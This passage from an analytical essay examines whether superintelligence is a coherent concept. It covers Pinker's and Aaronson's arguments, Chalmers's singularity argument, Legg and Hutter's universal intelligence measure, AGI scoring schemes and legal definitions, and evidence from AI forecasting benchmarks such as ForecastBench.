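Pinker then objected to recognition as a test, since anyone can claim to recognise a square circle. He argued instead that superintelligence is incoherent in the same sense as Superman's powers, because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world". Aaronson replied that nuclear bombs and digital computers once corresponded to no actual phenomenon either. So the important word in Pinker's sentence is "single".

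Aaronson imagines a nineteenth-century sceptic of the computer who sees no reason to put so many different abilities into one device. The sceptic also objects that even one of these abilities would be extremely hard to achieve, so there is no point in dreaming of them all. Aaronson thinks this would have been sound advice for engineers at the start of a century of work, but a bad argument that the device that eventually resulted made no sense. Similarly, Pinker's examples of how hard it is to automate even driving are reasons to expect a long wait for superintelligence, but they don't show that the concept is incoherent.

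Pinker has kept to his view since then, though its wording has shifted. *Steven Pinker on ChatGPT and AGI* (2023) quotes an interview in which he called the idea incoherent in the way that a "general machine" is, and expected that people would "probably always" have devices that beat them at some challenges and not at others. The comparison is awkward for him, because a programmable computer is a general machine for processing information. "Probably always" also belongs in a forecast rather than a charge of incoherence, since an incoherent thing is impossible, not just unlikely.

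In an open letter in the autumn of 2026, Pinker again criticised people who treat intelligence as a quantity that runs from animals through humans to an all-knowing AI. Scott Alexander quotes the passage in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and says he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will improve in the same way. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017 which used the fact that size has many dimensions (a snake is long but not tall) to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person, even though cruise ships are.

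Neither the joke nor the comparison of three minds used to answer Kelly shows that abilities share a mechanism. As evidence that they do, Alexander cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. This is evidence that abilities have risen together so far, which there is little reason to expect if intelligence is a set of separate gadgets, as Pinker describes it. It is weaker evidence of a single mechanism, because developers tend to give newer models more data and computing power at the same time, which could improve separate abilities together.

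### Humans, chimpanzees and the missing definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think intelligence can be a meaningful concept before anyone defines it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that over thirty years humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. There is a real difference between the two species, and it existed before any philosopher tried to define it. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for whatever produces that difference.

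People can refer to a thing before they understand it. They talked sensibly about fire for thousands of years before anyone knew about oxygen. Pinker's complaint that "smarter" has no meaning until someone defines it fails at least for large gaps in intelligence, because we don't need a theory of intelligence to know that humans are better at chemistry than other species.

But the label may cover several things. Language, long childhoods and building on other people's work all helped humans win those prizes, and a person who grew up without any of them would not win one. A chimpanzee raised among people wouldn't either, so something about the brain clearly matters too. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this looseness. They apply the word to what a system can do, especially how well it predicts and steers events, without specifying the internal processes.

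The bigger gap in the argument is that nobody has seen a mind that exceeds humans as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. People who feared fire had seen things burn, but we have only seen species less capable than ourselves. The comparison with chimpanzees makes such a mind easy to describe and weakens the claim that minds cannot differ that much, but it does not measure how far above the human level a mind could be.

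### Chalmers's argument for going beyond human intelligence

Chalmers tries to supply that upward step in his 2010 paper. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A listener at an earlier talk had complained in the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers would not define any of these terms. AI++ requires more intelligence than Bostrom's superintelligence does. Chalmers also assumes that extra speed does not count as extra intelligence, so the sped-up Einstein would not even be AI+.

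The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems:

1. If anyone creates human-level AI, they will use an extendible method.
2. People will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

The last two claims follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Some ways of making intelligence, such as human reproduction and brain simulation, are not extendible. Getting better at reproducing does not lead to smarter babies, and improving a simulation of Einstein only makes it more like Einstein. Chalmers therefore needs a different route from Aaronson's, although he thinks simulated brains could help people find one. He expects that people could improve a hand-written AI, a learning algorithm or an artificial form of evolution.

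This bears on Pinker's complaint about current AI. Language models come from machine learning, not brain simulation, and machine learning is one of the methods that Chalmers thought people could extend. Developers have already extended it through several generations. An opponent can still argue that the method will stop working near the human level, or that humans are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that any such limit lies exactly at the human level. In a reply to 26 commentaries on the paper, also titled *The Singularity*, he adds that the method does not have to work forever, because a small extension past the best human is enough for AI+.

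To get from there to AI++, Chalmers adds Good's idea that better machines will design better machines. He points out that this assumes an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence on some suitable scale, and each generation improves on the last by 10%, the 49th generation passes that mark. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

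Nobody knows which pattern would hold. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences pointed out that Good's reasoning also seems to predict a teaching explosion, since a "superteacher" could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still. Schools have had no such explosion. Chalmers suggests that human brains limit what teaching can achieve, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Designing AI may be different, but showing that would require evidence about designing AI.

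Chalmers also restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. This version needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. If better programs write better programs, and better programming improves scientific reasoning, then both abilities can increase rapidly together. This avoids Pinker's objection to "general intelligence" but depends on the link between the two abilities, which Chalmers grants may be strong for science and weak for wisdom or happiness.

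He admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. If evolution brought humans close to the best possible way of thinking, he would argue from speed and numbers instead. A being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond people, perhaps as humans are beyond dogs. That would require a speed-up of about 158 million times, far more than Aaronson's thousand. The real project also spent much of its time building factories.

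### From possible to likely

As Aaronson said in 2022, someone can accept his whole argument and still expect no superintelligence for thousands of years. He added that a person could consistently hold that all progress in AI so far had covered 0.00001% of the distance to it. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He based those odds on the history of AI and the difficulty of finding the right algorithms, and they do not follow from the claim that brains are machines.

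Aaronson has since become much more confident, for reasons mostly unrelated to Einstein. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) says the singularity, by which he means AI taking over progress, has already begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". He points to the mathematical problems that AI systems solved that summer, including Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

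He had given Davis a list of such feats in 2022. He thought the future would belong more to AI than to people once AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, design new kinds of fusion reactor from a vague description, and write literary masterpieces by the thousand. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced a proof concerning the Riemann hypothesis after working with Claude. The reactors and the literary masterpieces would test whether AI's progress in mathematics extends to engineering and art.

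None of these arguments requires a single machine that does everything. Aaronson's Einstein and Austen are separate minds. He thought even a collection of narrow AIs, each better than the best humans at its own job, would be reason enough to work on keeping AI in check. None of them would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, and Pinker could fairly call them gadgets. Aaronson would prefer that future to enslavement or annihilation, but he said people would be living in something like a preschool or retirement home run by the gadgets.

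## Attempts to define superintelligence by measurement

Pinker and Aaronson spent much of their exchange on what people would call superintelligence if they encountered it. Some researchers would rather define it by a formula or a test, with a score to reach, so that anyone who doubts a claim about superintelligence can check it. The most ambitious of these proposals covers every possible task.

### Universal intelligence

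*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, condenses about 70 definitions of intelligence into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, including a person pressing buttons. Pinker defines intelligence similarly but concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, whereas Legg and Hutter add them all up into a single measure.

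Legg and Hutter begin by expressing goals as numbers. After each action, the environment gives the agent a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one is right only 18% of the time and guessing two is right 81% of the time, so a player who notices the bias does far better than one who doesn't. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test can take this form.

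Comparing two agents in one environment is still awkward, because rewards arrive at different times. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores, then earns 1.0 in every round after that. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36, but the explorer catches up at round 640 and leads thereafter. To avoid choosing a cut-off by hand, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How rewards are spread over time then depends on the environment, and an agent's value in it, V, is the agent's expected total reward there.

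They include every environment that a computer program could describe, because they want the measure to reward flexibility. If the rules of chess changed, they point out, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, for the same reason that people prefer simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces those four numbers and then 58.

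The definition measures an environment's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million.

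The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. In words, take the reward that the agent can expect in each environment, multiply it by the weight of that environment, and add up the results.

On Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, Deep Blue scores very badly, since chess is one environment among infinitely many. It scores lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter call AIXI super intelligent, but Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with people. Legg and Hutter do not know how well people would score. The human brain is specialised for information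 from human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might already beat it on their measure.

### Why nobody can compute the score

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the main obstacle to the halting problem. To find the shortest program that produces a given output, someone would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what they print. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. A program that has run for a year may be about to print the answer or may run forever. K is therefore uncomputable, and so are the weights, the score and AIXI.

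Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no regularity, but nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so statisticians run a large set of tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could build a sequence that had a regular pattern but passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the clean definition and look for better tests.

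The comparison with randomness is a good defence of uncomputable definitions in general. It works less well for intelligence, because mathematicians largely agree on what randomness is, and there is no similar agreement about intelligence.

Researchers can estimate the score by generating random programs that describe environments and testing an agent in them. Legg and Joel Veness developed such a method in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), noting that the original measure was not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. But the estimate uses the same weights as the original, and *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that these favour the simplest problems very heavily. The weights also do not reflect difficulty. Legg and Hutter themselves imagine an extremely complex world that is easy because it gives full reward whatever the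 agent does. People who talk about superintelligence usually have physics, medicine or negotiation in mind, and success in thousands of tiny computer-generated worlds may be little evidence of ability in those fields.

### How the weights decide the ranking

A deeper problem with the weights is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another.

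For many purposes the choice of programming language hardly matters, because a fixed translator program can convert one language into another, so the shortest programs in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of the translator. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. They conceded that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

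Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They choose a machine that gives one environment nearly all the weight, for example 99.9%. In that environment, the first move AIXI would make leads to zero reward forever, and any other first move leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with a different move scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

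Leike and Hutter themselves call these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one except to construct a counterexample, so the result leaves open whether all sensible machines would give similar rankings. But no one has found a principled way to say which machines are sensible. Markus Müller tried to derive an answer from how easily different machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

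The same difficulty arises with ordinary tests, and two environments are enough to show it.

| Agent | First environment | Second environment | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

A beats B if the first environment gets more than about 55% of the weight, and otherwise B does at least as well. Nothing about A or B determines which weighting is right. C wins under every weighting because it has the best score in both environments, like the mind in the answer to Kelly that was ahead on every count. So the claim that a machine is better than every human at everything doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but claims about systems that are better at some things and worse at others require one, or at least an agreed set of weights.

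Bostrom's definition allows exceptions, since it says "practically every field". Suppose C scores only 0.1 in a third environment, where A scores 0.6, and the first two environments count equally. A overtakes C only if the third environment gets more than about 43% of the total weight. Someone could therefore deny that C is ahead without contradiction, but only by using a rather strange weighting.

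Leike and Hutter also prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent, including C, does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some. This is because for any agent, there is an environment that rewards exactly the choices that agent makes and penalizes any others. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result does little to undermine Bostrom's definition, which covers only the fields that people care about, though someone has to decide which fields those are.

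### Scoring AI against an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, drew up a list for AGI, which they define as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as a well-educated adult's. They took it from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built up from a century of test results. It has ten broad abilities:

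- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each is worth 10% of the total. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme or drawing circles quickly with a mouse.

On the measure proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide this gap by feeding a model very long inputs. The model can then reread earlier material instead of remembering it, until the material grows too long.

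The paper acknowledges that the equal weights are a choice, and warns that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired because it could not form memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, makes the same complaint about a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories. The system still gets nine points towards general intelligence for its speed.

Even equally weighted scores can be averaged in different ways. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies several to GPT-5's ten scores. The ordinary average is 58%, a point above the published total. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is 16%. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more influence, is 0%.

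One of the ten scores is zero, so a strict geometric mean would also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing the zero with a tiny positive number, and the 16% depends on the number chosen. A thousandth of full marks would give about 31%. Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%. The ordinary average would gain only three points, but the geometric mean would rise to roughly 55%.

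The ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which the geometric mean mostly prevents. Whether strength in one ability really makes up for weakness in another depends on the job. A model with no lasting memory can still translate a letter, but it would struggle to manage a building project for a year. Fourati prefers a score of 24%, which combines a range of averages, and notes that it is close to GPT-5's results of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test. That is weak support, because percentages on two different tests can be close by coincidence.

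None of these scores can identify a superintelligence, because the scale stops at 100%. An AI that barely matched an educated adult in all ten abilities would score the same as one far beyond every expert. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's words, and propose no test for it.

### Scales that include superintelligence

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" in 2023. It rates how well a system performs compared with people and, separately, how wide a range of tasks it can do. A general system reaches the top level, superintelligence, if it outperforms all humans. This threshold is clearer than Bostrom's but lower, since a system could meet it by being slightly better than the best person, without being "much" better.

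Even when a scale has named levels, readers can disagree about how it classifies a system. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the framework places leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the same framework classifies them as "Competent" narrow AI, not as AGI. The framework's own label for ChatGPT was "Emerging AGI".

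*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a much more detailed scale. It runs from software that follows a fixed script to superintelligence, and uses ten measures, including planning, memory, tool use and the cost of finished work. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.

One of its better ideas is a way to check whether a system has improved itself. Suppose an AI builds a new search index and its score on a fixed test rises from 0.78 to 0.84. Over the same period, an unchanged copy rises from 0.78 to 0.80, perhaps because the test conditions became easier. Only 0.04 of the AI's 0.06 gain then counts as self-improvement. Auditors can switch off the new index to see whether the gain disappears.

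A superintelligence has to meet six conditions:

1. It beats teams of human experts by a statistically significant margin in the families of tasks tested.
2. The pace of its self-improvement is not falling in at least 80% of those families, and falls only slightly in the rest.
3. It scores at least 0.9 out of 1 for coordination, for the accuracy of its stated probabilities and, if it controls a robot, for physical action.
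4. It scores at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
5. It keeps adding tools and revising itself, in ways that auditors can verify.
6. Its overall score is two large steps above the one that qualified it as a full AGI.

The first condition is precise, but an AI can meet it with a small lead if the test has enough tasks. "Statistically significant" means that a lead is unlikely to be luck, not that it is large. Suppose an AI beats the experts by one percentage point on average, and its lead on individual tasks has a standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks, the lead equals one standard error, so the AI fails Chojecki's suggested threshold of two. On 400 tasks, the standard error is half as large, so the same AI passes and its one-point lead counts as a "superhuman margin".

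The conditions about self-improvement also exclude some systems that Bostrom would include. An AI that far surpassed people in every science and then stopped improving would be a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition but not under Chojecki's.

Chojecki also proves a theorem that a "baby AGI", three levels up the scale, will become a superintelligence after a finite amount of time and resources. The proof assumes that each unit of resources adds at least a fixed amount to every measure still below its target and to the AI's lead over human experts. If memory has to rise by 0.2 and each unit adds at least 0.01, 20 units are enough. But people disagree about whether progress will stay that steady. If each gain were half the size of the last, as in one of the cases that follow from Chalmers's argument, the AI might never become a superintelligence.

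### Definitions in campaigns and laws

Campaigners and lawmakers have to use the word before there is a test for it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is Bostrom's idea in slightly different words, and "significantly" and "essentially" leave it just as vague.

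That vagueness does little harm in a petition, because people can oppose building such a system without knowing the exact threshold. It is a bigger problem in a law, since an official may have to decide whether a particular company has crossed that threshold.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that meets three requirements. It must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, and have the potential to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

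The second part sets a much lower bar than Bostrom does, because it would include an AI that only equalled people in most tasks, which is closer to the usual definitions of AGI. The third part adds the ability to self-modify, which Bostrom's definition leaves out and a highly capable system might lack. The bill could therefore fail to cover a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, or cover a system well short of one.

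The bill uses a different approach to decide which systems need evaluation. It covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials can check that number from a company's records, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. Trump's order of September 2026 is also easy to apply, because it gives the name "Super Intelligence" to almost all AI.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

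Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the quality it is meant to measure. A definition can be precise and still have little construct validity. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. That definition is precise enough for an accountant to apply, but a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

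Ordinary AI tests have a subtler version of this problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* notes that researchers give language models batteries of tests in mathematics, coding and science and treat the results as evidence about "general" intelligence. They have mostly done so without consulting psychologists, who have spent a century studying what such tests show about people. But the psychologists' findings may not apply to machines either, as Chollet argued using the example of the puzzle-solving program ANALOGY.

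Developers can also train a model on questions very similar to those in the test. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to see whether the score drops. This is a sensible check for memorised answers, but it can't show that the test contained the right questions.

Aguilera Briones shows what happens when several tests compete to define one word. The paper, from June 2026, takes the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform an educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It then applies rival families of definitions to evidence from 2024 and 2025:

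- Definitions that look at performance on tasks support the claim.
- Psychological batteries like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues do not, because of gaps such as memory.
- Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, does not either. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy.
- The "Levels of AGI" framework does not, since it keeps the usual meaning of AGI for a higher rung.
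- Economic definitions give no answer without evidence that AI is replacing workers.

The same systems therefore count as AGI under some definitions but not others. Aguilera Briones argues that better evidence about AI will not settle such disagreements, because the definitions measure different quantities, and suggests asking who wrote a definition, who gains from the result, who checks it and who may change the threshold. These questions are also useful for superintelligence, now that companies raise money by promising to build it.

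One person chose and scored the definitions in that study, and Aguilera Briones says others still need to repeat the exercise. The result also does not show that AGI is an incoherent idea, because most of the definitions give a clear answer and the contradiction disappears once each speaker says which definition they mean.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) finds the same pattern in arguments between experts. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says large language models are intelligent and understand language, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has said AI is not yet as smart as a house cat. Nguyen thinks such people are often judging different things, such as how well a system performs and how well it reasons or plans, and that separate words for these would make the debate clearer. Even then, two people discussing only planning could still disagree about how well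 AI does it.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any better test will produce a meaningful single score. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They reject the idea that AI is moving along a line from narrow systems through the human level to superintelligence.

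One argument against a single intelligence score is that it depends on which tasks researchers choose and how they weight them. Suppose researchers list every kind of mental task, decide how much each one matters, and combine a system's results into an overall score of 3.56. Someone else could choose a different list and weights that were about as reasonable and get a very different number. Including every task wouldn't solve the problem, because there is no neutral way to count tasks. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most human-made tests leave such things out.

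This is the disagreement over A and B again, and for uneven systems the argument seems right. A single score for today's AI depends heavily on what the score's designers chose to include. A sensible response is to publish the separate results, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and to report which rankings stay the same when the weights change. For example, a newer model that beats an older one on every test ranks higher on those tests however they are weighted.

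The argument does not rule out a system like C, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a separate reason to doubt that one will appear. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human brains and AI systems work differently, so they think very powerful but uneven AI is much more likely than AI that beats people at virtually everything. This prediction could turn out wrong, because one system can be better than another at every task on a list even if the two work very differently. A car, for example, is faster than a horse on every road, though it moves in a different way.

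Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view implies that neither a high IQ score nor one absurd mistake is enough to show whether an AI has broad abilities. For example, researchers have made changes to photographs that people can't see but that cause image-recognition software to give wildly wrong answers. Critics took this as proof that the software understood nothing, but later experiments found that it was responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

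## How far AI can exceed human performance

AI can exceed human performance at a task only if people fall short of the best possible performance. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires such room for improvement in practically every field, but some tasks have none. Anyone can learn in an afternoon never to lose at noughts and crosses, and even the best possible machine could only draw with such a player. Chess has plenty of room for improvement, because even world champions make mistakes that a good program can exploit.

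A superintelligence is at least possible if most of the fields people care about resemble chess in this way. If most resemble noughts and crosses, nothing could meet Bostrom's definition, because extra intelligence would not improve performance in them.

### Limits of tasks and limits of brains

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is the unusual case. They base their predictions about political forecasting and about persuading people against their own interests on the idea of "irreducible error", the error that remains because the outcome depends partly on chance. They argue that trained people already come close to that limit in many real-world tasks.

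Irreducible error can limit how far a superintelligence outperforms human forecasters. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election on all the available evidence, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses, for an average of 0.21. One who says 60% averages 0.22. A superintelligence with the same evidence could not average less than 0.21, so it would beat the weaker forecaster by only 0.01.

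Better evidence lowers the minimum error a forecaster can expect. For example, someone with a private poll that justified a forecast of 95% could expect a score of about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that irreducible error is not fixed for all time. They claim that heavy computation gives little advantage in forecasting. A machine wins at chess by examining far more positions than a person can, but they think a trained team with fairly simple software can already extract almost all the predictive information from the data available to forecasters.

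Replying in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander agrees that some tasks have a floor but sees no reason to put it at the human level, or even to think there is one human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million. He argues that the current record shouldn't be treated as the limit.

Alexander also points to the history of forecasting. An observer in 1980 might have taken professional pundits as the limit of forecasting ability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then found a small group of "superforecasters" who did much better, and later researchers found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could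 predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Alexander and Aaronson point out that evolution did not push brains to any limit. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 120 metres a second. A data centre has none of these restrictions. This is a good reason to believe that something could think better than a person, but it doesn't show that better thinking would help with a particular task. For example, people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, even though evolution never selected them for it, so better thinking would not improve their play.

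The history of forecasting is better evidence, because it concerns the task itself. But forecasting improved because people had training, data and software, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as human ability. They add that AI will often improve human performance too. A team that could copy the best AI forecaster would never lose to it, so their prediction could be wrong only if they keep their original limit, a trained team with "simple automated tools".

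Alexander thinks that version is a great test case. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), he wrote that he had thought about it for longer than any of their other predictions without finding a decisive refutation. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, they may also be right about persuasion and research. If it far surpasses those forecasters, people should expect it to far surpass humans in other skills too. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

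A limit in one skill is weak evidence of a limit in others. AI could stop at the human level in forecasting, because events such as elections are partly random, and still far exceed people in chemistry.

### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market questions" from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the answers when the models make forecasts, so the models cannot have memorised them.

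Earlier claims about AI forecasting often relied on tests using past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.0934 against 0.0952 for a human crowd, where lower is better. The system had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before its developers rescaled its probabilities, a correction they did not apply to the crowd. Its searches may also have turned up articles published after the events it was supposed to predict.

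In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every AI model on ForecastBench. By early 2026, their lead over the best models had fallen to 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress at the recent rate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

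In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to review their reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. On market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

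Failing to detect a difference does not prove that none exists, and the institute said that its results fitted parity better than an AI lead. The comparison also had little human data. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had been settled by August 2026. The newest AI systems answered none of the same questions, so the institute adjusts every score for question difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters. For market questions, it measures difficulty by the market's own error.

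Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from two years earlier. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, but in 2024 they mostly worked alone and hardly updated. This seriously weakens the result as evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about teams. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, noting that the human score is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member, while many of the AI scores come from a single model.

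### How much of the score comes from the market?

Good Judgment's other objection was that a system could look like an excellent forecaster by copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) estimates how well a forecaster would score by simply copying the market price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. On this scale, submitting the market price unchanged would score about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. ForecastBench's baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it. So those models got nearly all of their apparent skill from the price and would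 have scored higher by submitting it unchanged.

Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few of 527 entries will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, improving on the market's Brier score by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively. The margins of error are several times as large as the difference between these two improvements.

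The superforecasters also had the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so copying the prices does not explain why an AI matched their performance. But the analysis shows that both the AI and the superforecasters improved only a little on prices that already reflected the judgement of many traders. An AI far above the human level should be able to improve on those prices much more, if much more improvement is possible.

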